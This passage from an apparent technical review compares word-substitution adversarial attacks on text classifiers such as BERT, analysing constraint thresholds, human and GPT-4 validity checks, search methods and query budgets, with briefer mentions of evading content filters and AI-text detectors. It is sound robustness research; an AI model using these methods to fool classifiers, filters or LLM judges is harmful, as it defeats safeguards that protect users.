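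Hauser and colleagues object, conversely, that a cutoff placed where the average word pair is acceptable also rejects every acceptable pair below it, and their own workers approved some swaps at lower similarities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of pairs at a cosine of 0.9 are acceptable and 30% of pairs at 0.8 are. A threshold of 0.9 then admits some bad pairs and rejects some good ones, and moving it reduces one kind of error while increasing the other.

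### How far success falls

The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against BERT. It covers TextFooler, TFAdjusted, and an ablation, which removes one constraint at a time from TFAdjusted. MNLI is a collection of sentence pairs like SNLI, but from a wider range of writing.

| Attack | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0 | 93.2 | 86.6 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
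| TFAdjusted | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| TFAdjusted, no sentence threshold | 45.0 | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.2 | 44.4 |
| TFAdjusted, no word threshold | 87.1 | 74.6 | 52.9 | 69.8 | 82.7 |
| TFAdjusted, no grammar checker | 15.0 | 5.8 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 15.4 |

The ratings for preserved meaning rose from 3.41 to 4.06 on IMDB, from 3.05 to 3.94 on Yelp and from 3.37 to 4.18 on MR. Only Yelp remained below 4. Morris and colleagues didn't collect ratings for the two datasets of sentence pairs.

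These numbers are not fully consistent. The ablation lists TFAdjusted at 14.3% on MNLI rather than 14.8%. TextFooler's 85.0% on IMDB equals the rate calculated from Jin and colleagues' published accuracies, but when Morris and colleagues ran the attack on MR, they got 91.1% rather than 86.6%. At least part of the first row therefore probably describes Jin and colleagues' victim models, while the other rows describe different ones. These discrepancies of a few points are small compared with the drops of 71 to 88 points.

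The word threshold affects attack success most. Removing it raises success on Yelp from 5.3% to 74.6%, and on IMDB to slightly above TextFooler's, even with the sentence threshold still at 0.98. This is probably because changing one word barely changes the vector for a 215-word review, so the attack can swap in quite distant words and still pass the sentence test. Removing the grammar checker raises success by less than two percentage points on every dataset, either because the other thresholds already reject most ungrammatical swaps or because the checker misses them.

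Hauser and colleagues attacked BERT on AG News and on Yelp reviews of under 80 words, using looser thresholds than TFAdjusted's and USE as the sentence encoder. They also compared each candidate with the original text, whereas the published attack compares it with the current text.

| Minimum word cosine | Minimum USE cosine | Compared with | AG News success (%) | Yelp success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
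| 0.5 | None | – | 88.8 | 91.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | Current text | 85.0 | 90.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | Original text | 25.0 | 49.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | Original text | 22.5 | 42.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | Original text | 11.6 | 25.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | Original text | 7.5 | 11.1 |

TextFooler's sentence test, as published, hardly restricts the attack. Removing it raises success by only 3.8 points on AG News and 0.9 on Yelp. If the test instead compares against the original text, with the same cutoffs, success on AG News falls by 60 points. Jin and colleagues' prose and pseudocode leave this comparison ambiguous, and the choice affects results more than most of the threshold differences between papers. Anyone who reports a sentence threshold should therefore also say which two texts it compares.

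### What strict thresholds let through

Raising a cosine threshold for word similarity filters out some bad substitutes but favors others. Chiang and Lee tested how well such a threshold separates synonyms that fit a word's sense in its sentence from other substitutes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.980 against antonyms, but only 0.627 against synonyms for a different sense of the word and 0.433 against other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend". A score below 0.5 means that these other forms are usually closer to the original word than the fitting synonyms are, so a stricter threshold favors changes of tense, number or word class.

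The opening example of "film" becoming "films" comes from TFAdjusted. That change is grammatical, but Chiang and Lee found that the attack often put verbs into the wrong form. To test LanguageTool, which should have caught these errors, they took 1,039 AG News texts in which it found no mistakes and put about 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form. LanguageTool reported an average of 0.97 errors per text. Morris and colleagues give TFAdjusted's rate of grammatical errors as 0%, but the rate had to be zero because they used LanguageTool both to filter the texts and to count the errors.

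Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, also found that the checker misses errors that people notice. They surveyed 378 people about the output of nine attacks. Participants thought the attack had introduced grammatical errors in 40.6% of the altered texts they saw beside the originals, while LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%.

Their other grammar result is less reliable. They conclude that people are less suspicious of texts in which they see errors, but the questionnaire asked "Does the text respect grammar rules?", and the researchers may have counted "yes" answers as reports of errors. Among altered texts, participants suspected a computer in 44.6% of the "yes" cases and 73.0% of the "no" cases. If these are answers to the question as printed, participants were more suspicious of ungrammatical texts, as one would expect. This mistake would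 also explain why BERT-Attack has the lowest share of texts with errors (23.7%) but the highest share with introduced errors (55.4%).

### Keeping the label or keeping the meaning

If an altered review is still negative but the classifier labels it positive, the classifier is wrong, even if the review's meaning has changed slightly. Some researchers therefore ask judges to label the text. Dyrmishi and colleagues used TextAttack to attack DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on three sentiment datasets. Each participant labelled five originals and five altered versions of other texts, all at most 50 words long. Participants gave the correct label to 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts.

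The results varied widely between attacks. For BAE and CLARE, another attack that takes substitutes from a masked language model, the figure was 55.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. For TextFooler it was 85.9%, not significantly lower than for the original texts. Yet participants gave TextFooler's texts an average of only 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 4 for how well they preserved the original meaning. The researchers deliberately included texts with up to 40% of their words changed, so these averages don't describe what each attack typically produces.

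The gap between the two standards is even wider on long texts. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) attacked RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, on 170 IMDB reviews. TextFooler succeeded on 99.4% of them, and independent raters found that 93% of the successful attacks preserved the review's sentiment. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest" in one negative review, but raters still gave the review the most negative score, presumably because the rest was plainly hostile.

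Roughly nine out of ten reviews therefore had an adversarial example with the right label, whereas TFAdjusted, which must preserve meaning, succeeded on 13.9% of IMDB reviews. The victim models differ, and Mozes and colleagues left out texts rated at the exact midpoint of the sentiment scale, which probably makes the attacks look more successful. But most of the gap must come from the choice of standard.

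Even under the label standard, results vary widely between studies. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) reports a small human evaluation on sentences about finance, in which a new attack kept the true label in 59% of cases and the strongest rival did so in 50%. The paper attributes the variation across the literature mainly to the lack of standard settings for measuring label preservation.

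The choice should depend on what the attacker wants. Someone trying to get an insult past a filter needs readers to recognize the insult and may not care whether the wording looks odd. The sender of a phishing email needs the message to look genuine. In a study of whether a sentiment classifier reads reviews correctly, an altered review must at least keep its original label, and a paper that uses a stricter standard should say why.

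### Suspicion needs its own measure

Morris and colleagues mixed original MR reviews with altered ones and asked workers which were real. Workers were right 69.2% of the time when TextFooler had altered the reviews and 58.8% of the time when TFAdjusted had, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study thought a computer had altered 60.33% of the adversarial texts and 21.43% of the originals.

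A yes-or-no question doesn't record how sure people are. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) collected 3,715 ratings of movie reviews on a scale from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the text and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Original reviews averaged 2.05 and altered ones 2.42. Reviews altered by TextFooler averaged 2.24, which was not significantly different from the originals, and those altered by BAE averaged 2.68.

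The share of texts rated suspicious depends on the cutoff. If only ratings of 4 and 5 count as suspicious, people suspected 27% of the altered texts and 17% of the originals. If every rating above 1 counts, the figures are 71% and 61%. The second cutoff brings the figure for altered texts closer to Dyrmishi and colleagues' 60.33%, but it also classifies most of the original reviews as suspicious.

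Ratings of suspicion had almost no correlation with usual similarity scores such as BLEU (−0.057), which counts shared word sequences, and BERTScore (−0.094), which compares texts using a language model's word vectors. Researchers therefore can't expect a similarity threshold to reject suspicious texts reliably. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that suspicion rises with the share of changed words, so TFAdjusted's texts may have looked more natural because the attack changed fewer words, 11.1% on MR against TextFooler's 18.9%.

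Tonni and colleagues also trained a model to predict suspicion and added it to TextFooler as a constraint. In 18 of 23 pairs, judges thought the constrained version looked more like human writing. The model's predictions correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.515), and 23 pairs is a small test, but the approach at least measures suspicion, which is the right property.

A simpler filter would forbid changes to names. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, had people rate how close TextFooler's versions were to the originals, from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). The average was 2.82 on Trustpilot customer reviews and 3.12 when the attack had changed a name, as when it turned "the us and china" into "the us and porcelain". But names and two other kinds of odd change explained less than 1% of the variation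 in ratings, so this rule would remove some embarrassing examples but would not improve the average rating much.

### Language models as judges

Human ratings are too slow to collect for every candidate text in an attack. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, gave language models and expert raters the same instructions and questions about adversarial and other texts, and found that the models gave higher ratings to the texts that the experts preferred.

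In *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 altered texts with the changed words marked and had it rate, from 1 to 5, how much of the original meaning each text kept. The table shows attack success rates before and after they counted invalid examples as failures. A2T is a substitution attack built for use in model training.

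| Attack | Success (%) | Average USE similarity | After human check (%) | After GPT-4 check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 80.1 | 86.1 | 45.2 | 39.7 |
| BAE | 99.6 | 86.9 | 11.7 | 13.3 |
| PWWS | 87.6 | 86.3 | 29.0 | 29.1 |
| TextFooler | 98.8 | 86.5 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| Faster GeneticAttack | 94.3 | 85.8 | 28.8 | 35.3 |

The five attacks have nearly the same average USE similarity, but their success rates after the human check range from 11.7% to 45.2%. BAE has the highest similarity and the lowest success rate after the check. The rates after GPT-4's check are within 6.5 percentage points of the human ones, which is close enough to tell a good attack from a bad one but not to rank PWWS against the faster GeneticAttack.

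Readers should be cautious about the settings behind BAE's 99.6%. In the same paper, BAE succeeds against BERT on AG News 96.8% of the time, while Hauser and colleagues measured 14.27% with the toolkit's recipe. Zhou and colleagues almost certainly ran a much looser version, so part of BAE's sharp drop after checking comes from their settings, not the published attack.

They also report that GPT-4 and human scores are within one point of each other 99% of the time. This is a lenient test on a five-point scale, since a judge who always answered 3 would be within one point of every human score from 2 to 4.

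Because GPT-4 is expensive to run inside an attack, they trained a small model to imitate its scores. An attack must still set a threshold on the small model's scale. TextFooler's success rate against BERT on AG News falls from 93.3% to 23.3% when examples must score at least 2, and to 5.9% when they must score at least 3.

Agreement with people also doesn't guarantee a good filter, because a filter that combines several reasonable tests can be much stricter than any one of them. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) covers restaurant reviews that crowd workers had edited to change what they said about the food or the service. The language model gpt-oss-120b agreed with the human majority on whether an edit had changed a given opinion in 92% of pairs, about as often as a single worker agreed with the majority of the others. But the study's rule for accepting edits rejected half of the edits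 that were correct by the human labels, partly for poor fluency or for other changes of meaning that the labels didn't cover.

Language models used as judges can also wrongly count attacks as successful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared language models with human labelers on whether another model's output was harmful, and found that the models' accuracy fell almost to chance when the attacks or victim models changed. Some attacks owed much of their measured success to harmless outputs that the judge labeled harmful. An attack that uses a language model as a constraint runs a similar risk, because a search over many candidates will tend to find the ones that the model wrongly accepts.

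Researchers therefore still check language-model judges by hand. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), on evading detectors of AI-written text, combines GPT-4o ratings with three people's judgments of 300 pairs. It concludes that at least 92% of the rewrites remained fluent and on topic, an easier standard than preserving the meaning.

### Reading a low success rate

TFAdjusted's 5.3% on Yelp could mean that BERT resists nearly all valid substitutions, or that valid adversarial examples exist but the search misses them or the thresholds reject them.

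The ablation changes one constraint at a time and keeps the search the same. It shows that the thresholds, above all the one for words, cause most of the drop in attack success, but not whether the rejected texts were bad. Without the word threshold, success on Yelp rises back to 74.6%, but the additional adversarial examples could be good, bad or a mixture. The human scores can't answer this, because judges rated only the texts that each attack produced. The scores show that TFAdjusted's texts are better than TextFooler's, but they don't measure the quality of the texts that TFAdjusted's thresholds ruled out.

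A weak search is easier to test for, since a researcher can run a different search under the same constraints. When Morris and colleagues gave TFAdjusted the search method from GeneticAttack, success on MR rose only from 10.6% to 12.0%. For short texts, a strict word threshold may make it possible to try every allowed combination of substitutions. If each of the seven replaceable words in the Philip Glass sentence had one neighbor above the 0.9 threshold, there would be only 2⁷ − 1 = 127 altered texts to test.

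Telling whether a model is robust or a filter is too strict takes evidence from outside the filter. Mozes and colleagues also asked 43 crowd workers to fool RoBERTa by hand, changing single words while keeping the meaning and grammar. The workers saw how each change affected the model and succeeded on 48.8% of the reviews. Independent raters judged that 58% of these successes kept their sentiment, and their naturalness was not significantly different from that of the algorithms' examples. People therefore found an adversarial example that kept the sentiment for roughly 28% of the reviews, twice TFAdjusted's rate on IMDB. The two rates come from different models and different standards for a valid example, so the comparison is only weak evidence that TFAdjusted misses some valid examples.

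Hauser and colleagues reach a much lower estimate for the attacks they studied. They count an attack as valid only if every swap in it is valid:

P(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) × qⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, and q is the share of single swaps that judges rated at least 5 out of 7. For TextFooler q is about 0.24, so an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid, and one that changes three has a 1.4% chance. Averaging each attack's chances over its p(i) gives an estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successes are valid and about 1% of BAE's.

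They consider these estimates optimistic, partly because several acceptable changes together may add up to an unacceptable one. But the formula assumes that good swaps are spread randomly across texts. If some texts are easier to alter well, good swaps will cluster in them, and more attacks will be valid than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where each text has only good swaps or only bad ones, 24% of TextFooler's successes would be valid. In Zhou and colleagues' human check of whole texts, about 18% were valid.

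These estimates also cover only the examples that an attack returned. TextFooler stops at the first text that changes the label, so it may return an invalid example even when a valid one exists.

Human ratings of the texts that the strict filter rejects are missing. A researcher can run the attack without the word threshold, take 100 of the successful texts that the threshold would have rejected, mix them with texts that passed, and ask raters the usual question about meaning. Suppose 20 of the 100 average at least 4. On Yelp, the threshold accounts for about 69 percentage points of attack success, so around 14% of the reviews would have a valid adversarial example that TFAdjusted missed, in addition to the 5.3% it reported. If none of the 100 reached 4, the low success rate would be much better evidence that BERT is robust to this kind of change.

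## Comparing search methods, word rankings and query budgets in one search space

Researchers can only tell whether a new attack has a better search method than an old one, or just looser constraints, by running both searches in the same search space, on the same texts and against the same model. When Morris and colleagues did this for TextFooler and GeneticAttack, GeneticAttack's search, which had looked weaker, was slightly stronger.

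TextFooler's published success rate on IMDB was slightly higher than GeneticAttack's. Morris and colleagues ran GeneticAttack's genetic algorithm and TextFooler's greedy search under TextFooler's constraints on 1,000 MR reviews, with BERT as the victim model. They then ran both searches under TFAdjusted's strict constraints.

| Constraints | Search | Success (%) | Words changed (%) | Average queries |
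|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Greedy with word ranking | 91.1 | 18.9 | 77.0 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0 | 17.2 | 3,225.7 |
| TFAdjusted's | Greedy with word ranking | 10.6 | 11.1 | 27.1 |
| TFAdjusted's | Genetic | 12.0 | 11.0 | 4,431.6 |

The genetic algorithm did better under both sets of constraints, so a better search can't explain TextFooler's published lead. Morris and colleagues attribute the lead to looser constraints, which is the remaining explanation. This is an argument by elimination, since they ran neither search under GeneticAttack's original constraints, but the sizes of the effects support it. Changing the search moved the success rate by 3.9 points under the loose constraints and 1.4 points under the strict ones, while changing the constraints moved it by more than 80 points.

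The genetic algorithm had a small advantage, but it needed 42 times as many queries as the greedy search under TextFooler's constraints and 164 times as many under TFAdjusted's.

### Testing a new search in the old search space

Yoo and colleagues' general rule is that a new search method has to run in the search space of the method it is supposed to beat. The worst violation they cite is a 2019 attack by Huangzhao Zhang and colleagues, which makes random changes to a text and keeps each one with a probability that depends on the quality of the result. Zhang and colleagues claimed to beat GeneticAttack, but unlike GeneticAttack, their attack had no constraints to preserve meaning. Yoo and colleagues could not replicate the results and left the attack out of their comparison. The papers that introduced PWWS and PSO held the search space constant but tested only a few rival search methods.

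Running both searches in the new space is also a controlled comparison, but the result may hold only in that space. In the results below, the PWWS ranking beats a simpler one by about 3 points in one search space and by 20 in another. Authors who design a search and a search space together could easily end up with a space that suits their search, so it is worth testing both searches in the old space too.

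The code also has to keep each method inside the search space. The original genetic and PSO programs combine two altered texts without checking the result against the constraints. Suppose one version of "dull, lifeless film" replaces "dull", another replaces "lifeless", and each passes the sentence test. A text with both swaps may fail it, so these programs could return texts that a greedy search would have to reject. Yoo and colleagues added the missing check to both. Their genetic algorithm retries a failed combination up to 20 times and, if none passes, copies one of the two texts it was combining.

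### Five ways to rank words

Ranking-based searches follow the same greedy procedure as TextFooler but can measure a word's importance differently. Yoo and colleagues compared four measures and a control:

- Unknown token: replace the word with a placeholder that stands for any word outside the model's vocabulary, and measure how far the probability of the correct label falls. This takes one query per word.
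- Deletion: TextFooler's method, which also takes one query per word.
- PWWS: multiply the fall from the unknown-token test by the largest gain that any permitted substitute for the word achieves. This takes one query per word and another for every permitted substitute.
- Gradient: calculate how sensitive the model's error is to small changes in the word's vector. A single calculation covers all the words, but the attacker needs access to the model's inner workings.
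- Random order: skip the ranking, to see how much it contributes.

### What each search costs

Plain greedy search doesn't use a word ranking. In each round, it tests every permitted swap of every word it hasn't changed yet and keeps the best one. Beam search does the same but carries the best few texts into the next round, which makes one bad early swap less likely to ruin the attack.

The genetic algorithm and PSO both improve a population of texts. In each generation, the genetic algorithm tests the substitutes for one word in each text. PSO tests swaps of every word in each text, and combines each text with its own best version so far and with the best text in the population.

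Yoo and colleagues give a formula for how the number of queries grows in each search. In these formulas, W is the number of words, T the number of permitted substitutes per word, b the number of texts that beam search keeps, p the population size and g the number of generations. The last two columns use T = 10, b = 8, and the p = 60 and g = 20 that Yoo and colleagues used.

| Search | Queries grow with | 20 words | 150 words |
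|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy with word ranking | W × T | 200 | 1,500 |
| Greedy | W² × T | 4,000 | 225,000 |
| Beam | b × W² × T | 32,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Genetic | g × p × T | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| PSO | g × p × W × T | 240,000 | 1,800,000 |

These are rough upper limits, and real attacks stop well short of them because they end at the first success. But they explain why the best search method depends on text length. Beam search is practical on a sentence but very slow on a long review, whereas the genetic algorithm's query count doesn't depend on length.

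### Ten searches in three search spaces

Yoo and colleagues ran these searches in three search spaces. All three require a substitute to have the same part of speech as the original word, and all three forbid changing stop words or changing the same word twice.

- Embedding space: counter-fitted neighbors with a word cosine of at least 0.9 and a BERTScore of at least 0.9 for the whole text.
- HowNet space: HowNet substitutes with a BERTScore of at least 0.9.
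- WordNet space: WordNet synonyms with an angular USE similarity of at least 0.9, which is a cosine of 0.951.

They chose 0.9 because Morris and colleagues had found that high thresholds preserve meaning. But the human ratings behind that number were for word vectors, so they don't support a cutoff of 0.9 on BERTScore or USE.

Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT and an LSTM, using 1,000 texts each from Yelp and SNLI and 500 from MR. They report results for every combination of model and dataset except the LSTM on SNLI. The table gives the results for BERT on Yelp with unlimited queries. Each cell has the success rate in percent and, in parentheses, the average number of queries per successful attack.

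| Search | Embedding space | HowNet space | WordNet space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking: unknown token | 33.2 (187) | 92.3 (344) | 55.3 (232) |
| Ranking: deletion | 33.7 (189) | 91.9 (364) | 54.3 (238) |
| Ranking: PWWS | 35.3 (259) | 95.1 (1,300) | 58.2 (395) |
| Ranking: gradient | 33.2 (55) | 77.6 (189) | 53.7 (94) |
| Random order | 29.9 (61) | 72.3 (279) | 53.9 (118) |
| Greedy | 39.5 (810) | 93.2 (3,668) | 63.2 (1,480) |
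| Beam, 4 texts | 42.0 (2,857) | 95.0 (10,766) | 65.9 (5,033) |
| Beam, 8 texts | 42.7 (5,546) | 95.6 (19,810) | 67.3 (9,674) |
| Genetic | 37.6 (5,098) | 89.3 (11,015) | 62.1 (8,257) |
| PSO | 47.2 (20,279) | 96.6 (62,346) | 74.9 (28,971) |

The search space affects attack success far more than the search method does. With the unknown-token ranking, the attack succeeds on 33.2%, 55.3% or 92.3% of the same reviews depending on the space, a range of 59 points. Within one space, the five word orders differ by about 5 points in the embedding and WordNet spaces and by 23 in the HowNet space. A paper that paired random word order with HowNet would report 72.3% success and appear to beat a PSO attack on counter-fitted embeddings, which succeeds on 47.2%.

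In the embedding space, random order is only 3.3 points behind the unknown-token ranking. Without a query budget, a ranking-based search eventually reaches every word, so the order matters mainly because early swaps use up some of the permitted difference from the original text. Most words in the embedding space have few permitted substitutes, so early swaps use up little of it. HowNet offers many more substitutes, and a search that starts with unimportant words probably uses much of the permitted difference on them, which would explain why random order is 20 points behind there.

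The most thorough search, PSO, uses far more queries for a small gain in success rate. In the HowNet space, it averages 62,346 queries per success and succeeds 96.6% of the time, while the unknown-token ranking averages 344 and succeeds 92.3% of the time.

On shorter texts, the search methods differ less in the number of queries they use, and the pattern of results changes. The next table gives the same figures for BERT on MR and SNLI, without the smaller beam.

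| Search | MR, embedding | MR, HowNet | MR, WordNet | SNLI, embedding | SNLI, HowNet | SNLI, WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking: unknown token | 17.8 (28) | 53.6 (58) | 55.6 (40) | 19.3 (22) | 85.1 (47) | 47.3 (30) |
| Ranking: deletion | 17.0 (29) | 53.6 (59) | 54.0 (40) | 18.5 (22) | 84.8 (47) | 46.7 (30) |
| Ranking: PWWS | 21.0 (41) | 73.6 (205) | 58.2 (71) | 19.8 (26) | 86.9 (116) | 49.1 (42) |
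| Ranking: gradient | 19.8 (14) | 56.6 (46) | 53.4 (24) | 18.8 (5) | 68.4 (25) | 46.9 (10) |
| Random order | 17.6 (12) | 48.8 (49) | 53.4 (24) | 18.3 (5) | 82.6 (30) | 46.2 (11) |
| Greedy | 20.6 (35) | 78.6 (214) | 59.4 (69) | 19.8 (7) | 87.3 (77) | 49.6 (19) |
| Beam, 8 texts | 21.8 (175) | 81.2 (632) | 65.8 (303) | 20.1 (18) | 89.4 (125) | 52.6 (49) |
| Genetic | 21.8 (516) | 80.0 (1,670) | 65.6 (1,063) | 20.0 (78) | 89.0 (477) | 52.2 (250) |
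| PSO | 21.8 (2,413) | 82.4 (2,039) | 65.4 (2,078) | 20.1 (1,248) | 89.1 (398) | 51.9 (975) |

On MR in the embedding space, beam search, the genetic algorithm and PSO all reach a success rate of exactly 21.8%. Such different methods would be unlikely to get the same result unless they had found nearly every adversarial example in the space. Their results on SNLI are also nearly identical, at 20.0% or 20.1%. In these cases, the low success rate comes from the small search space rather than a weak search.

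On Yelp, PSO finds adversarial examples in the embedding space for 47.2% of the reviews, so at least that many have one. The unknown-token ranking misses at least 29% of the reviews that have one. TFAdjusted's 5.3% success rate on Yelp also came from a ranking-based search, so its strict constraints probably allow somewhat more successes than that search found.

The ranking-based searches trail plain greedy search most on MR in the HowNet space, where the unknown-token ranking reaches 53.6% and greedy search 78.6%. On Yelp, in the same space, the gap is less than one point. A 20-word review probably allows only one or two swaps before its BERTScore drops below 0.9, so changing the wrong word first can end the attack. A long review allows more swaps, so the attack can still succeed after a poor first choice.

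The LSTM was easier to fool than BERT, but the pattern was similar. On Yelp, its results ranged from 47.4% (random order) to 54.9% (PSO) in the embedding space and from 88.3% to 98.8% in the HowNet space.

Two of the more complicated methods compared poorly with simpler searches. The genetic algorithm used more queries than the larger beam search in 11 of the 15 combinations of model, dataset and search space, and had a higher success rate in only one. PWWS ranking beat the simpler rankings, but in 8 of the 15 combinations it used more queries than plain greedy search, which on average succeeded 2.5% more often.

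Searches with similar success rates can produce quite different texts. Yoo and colleagues compared the altered texts in cases where every search had succeeded. For BERT on Yelp in the embedding space, the larger beam search changed 3.2% of the words, the unknown-token ranking 6.5%, PSO 6.6% and random order 8.2%. Texts with fewer changes were generally closer to the originals on USE and more natural as measured by a language model. This is a reason to spend the extra queries on beam search when human judges will see the altered texts, even where a ranking-based search succeeds almost as often.

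Anyone rebuilding the ranking-based search should work from the released code, because the printed pseudocode ends the search at the first word with no permitted substitute. In a strict search space, many words have no permitted substitute, so a search that followed the pseudocode would fail on most texts. The published success rates suggest that Yoo and colleagues' program moves on to the next word instead.

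### Success within a fixed budget

An attacker who pays for each query, or who might be noticed, can't run a search to the end. Yoo and colleagues therefore also plotted the success rate against the number of queries allowed per text, up to 20,000 on Yelp and 3,000 on MR and SNLI. On Yelp and MR, the ranking-based searches have the highest success rates at small budgets, but greedy and beam search overtake them at larger ones. The genetic algorithm and PSO lag behind.

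At the smallest budgets, random order and the gradient ranking beat the unknown-token and deletion rankings, which use one query per word before trying any swaps. On Yelp in the embedding space, the unknown-token ranking averages 126 more queries per success than random order, and these ranking queries probably account for most of the difference. Once the budget covers them, the unknown-token and deletion rankings beat random order. They also matched or beat the gradient ranking in 12 of 15 combinations, so an attacker without access to the model's inner workings loses little.

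On SNLI, ranking the words always uses more queries than it saves. In the embedding space, plain greedy search needs 7 queries per success and the unknown-token ranking needs 22, which is 17 more than random order. The second sentence has only about 8 words, so the program probably ranked the words of both sentences. If the attack could alter only the second, as in the TextFooler recipe, more than half of the ranking queries went to words it could not change.

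Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, measured how steeply TextFooler's success rate depends on the query budget. For each dataset, they set one budget well below TextFooler's average number of queries, one near it and one above it. The table shows the attack's success rate against BERT on 500 texts per dataset.

| Dataset | Average words | TextFooler's average queries | Budgets | Success at each budget (%) |
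|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 110 | 50 / 100 / 150 | 13.7 / 51.9 / 73.2 |
| AG News | 43 | 255 | 100 / 200 / 300 | 16.1 / 36.2 / 55.9 |
| Yelp | 152 | 406 | 200 / 400 / 600 | 32.2 / 63.0 / 80.1 |
| IMDB | 215 | 733 | 400 / 700 / 1,000 | 40.3 / 66.0 / 75.0 |

On MR, tripling the budget raises the success rate more than fivefold. A budget close to the average number of queries the attack needs still lowers its success rate considerably, because many texts need more than the average. On long texts, ranking the words uses much of the budget. With 200 queries, ranking every word of a 152-word review leaves fewer than 50 for trying substitutes.

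### Attacks that see only the label

Guo and colleagues set these budgets for a different kind of attack, in which the attacker sees the model's label but no probabilities. Such an attacker can't rank words the way TextFooler does, because most single changes leave the label unchanged. The usual approach is to replace words at random until the label flips, then use the remaining queries to bring the text closer to the original. Guo and colleagues count the queries for the random start against the budget. Other researchers should do the same, since the start can use a large share of the queries on a short text.

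Every label-only attack in Guo and colleagues' comparison uses the same random start and therefore has the same success rate, 90.7% on MR with 50 queries. The attacks differ in how much of the text they leave altered. At that budget, their own attack, LBA, changed 14.0% of the words in MR reviews, and its closest rival changed 21.6%. A budget curve for attacks of this type should plot the share of words changed or the similarity, since the success rate depends almost entirely on the start.

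The gap between 90.7% and 13.7% does not show that random replacement is a better search than TextFooler's. Guo and colleagues filter the random substitutes by part of speech but describe no similarity threshold for them, so the label-only attacks work in a looser search space. Ten volunteers who labelled MR reviews altered by LBA, this time with 100 queries, gave the original sentiment only 70.4% of the time.

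### Reusing answers from earlier texts

Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BufferSearch*, reduced the cost of TextFooler's search by keeping a record of which substitutes had worked before. BufferSearch runs as follows:

1. Rank the words by deletion, as in TextFooler.
2. Each time the attack tests a substitute, record how far it lowered the probability of the correct label. File the result under the original word and that label.
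3. When the same word comes up in a later text with the same label, sort the recorded substitutes by their average effect and pick the one 30% of the way down the list as a benchmark.
4. Test only the substitutes whose recorded effects are significantly larger than the benchmark's. If the word has no record yet, test all of its neighbors, up to 50.

Step 4 uses Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the two groups vary equally:

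t = (m_c − m_b) / √(s_c²/n_c + s_b²/n_b)

For the candidate (c) and the benchmark (b), m is the average effect, s² is the variance and n is the number of recorded uses. The candidate stays if t exceeds a cutoff, which Lv and colleagues set loosely, at a significance level of 0.3.

Across three models and three datasets, BufferSearch used 22% to 47% fewer queries than TextFooler, and 32.6% fewer on average. For BERT on MR, BufferSearch lowered the model's accuracy from 90.4% to 10.5% with 86 queries per text, while TextFooler lowered it to 9.5% with 145. On IMDB, BufferSearch lowered accuracy to 11.7% with 502 queries, and TextFooler lowered it to 11.2% with 694. Lv and colleagues also capped the queries, at 30 to 750 for MR and 100 to 2,500 for the longer texts. At the small caps, BufferSearch found several times as many adversarial examples as TextFooler or PWWS, but at the large caps the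 three attacks found similar numbers.

The attack saves queries only when it is used on many texts against the same model. Someone who wants to alter one review has no record to use and needs as many queries as TextFooler. Lv and colleagues also tested records built from up to 10,000 other texts, which helped only slightly, so the benefit levels off fairly early. A comparison that leaves out the queries used to build the record understates how many the attack needs.

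The comparison with PWWS is weaker because Lv and colleagues don't describe the synonym set they gave it. They build BufferSearch's set much as TextFooler does, whereas PWWS originally used WordNet. PWWS uses almost the same number of queries on MR for all three victim models (285 or 286), as expected of a method that tests every substitute before ranking the words. A different synonym set could change that number a lot. In Yoo and colleagues' results for BERT on MR, PWWS averages between 41 and 205 queries depending on the search space.

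### Small budgets can make a model look robust

The budget matters even more when a researcher compares a defended model with an undefended one. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested this on retrievers, which score passages by their relevance to a search query. The attack inserted, deleted or swapped characters and words in an irrelevant passage until the model ranked it first. Tamber and colleagues used beam search with two budgets to attack an ordinary retriever and one they had trained to resist such edits.

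| Budget | Candidates tested, at most | Success, ordinary model (%) | Success, trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 texts, 8 variants each, 128 steps | 8,192 | 72.16 | 9.28 |
| 16 texts, 16 variants each, 512 steps | 131,072 | 99.66 | 78.01 |

The training seems to have cut the attack's success by 63 points with the small budget, but the cut is 22 points with the large one. The training made the model harder to attack, but mostly by raising the number of queries an attacker needs.

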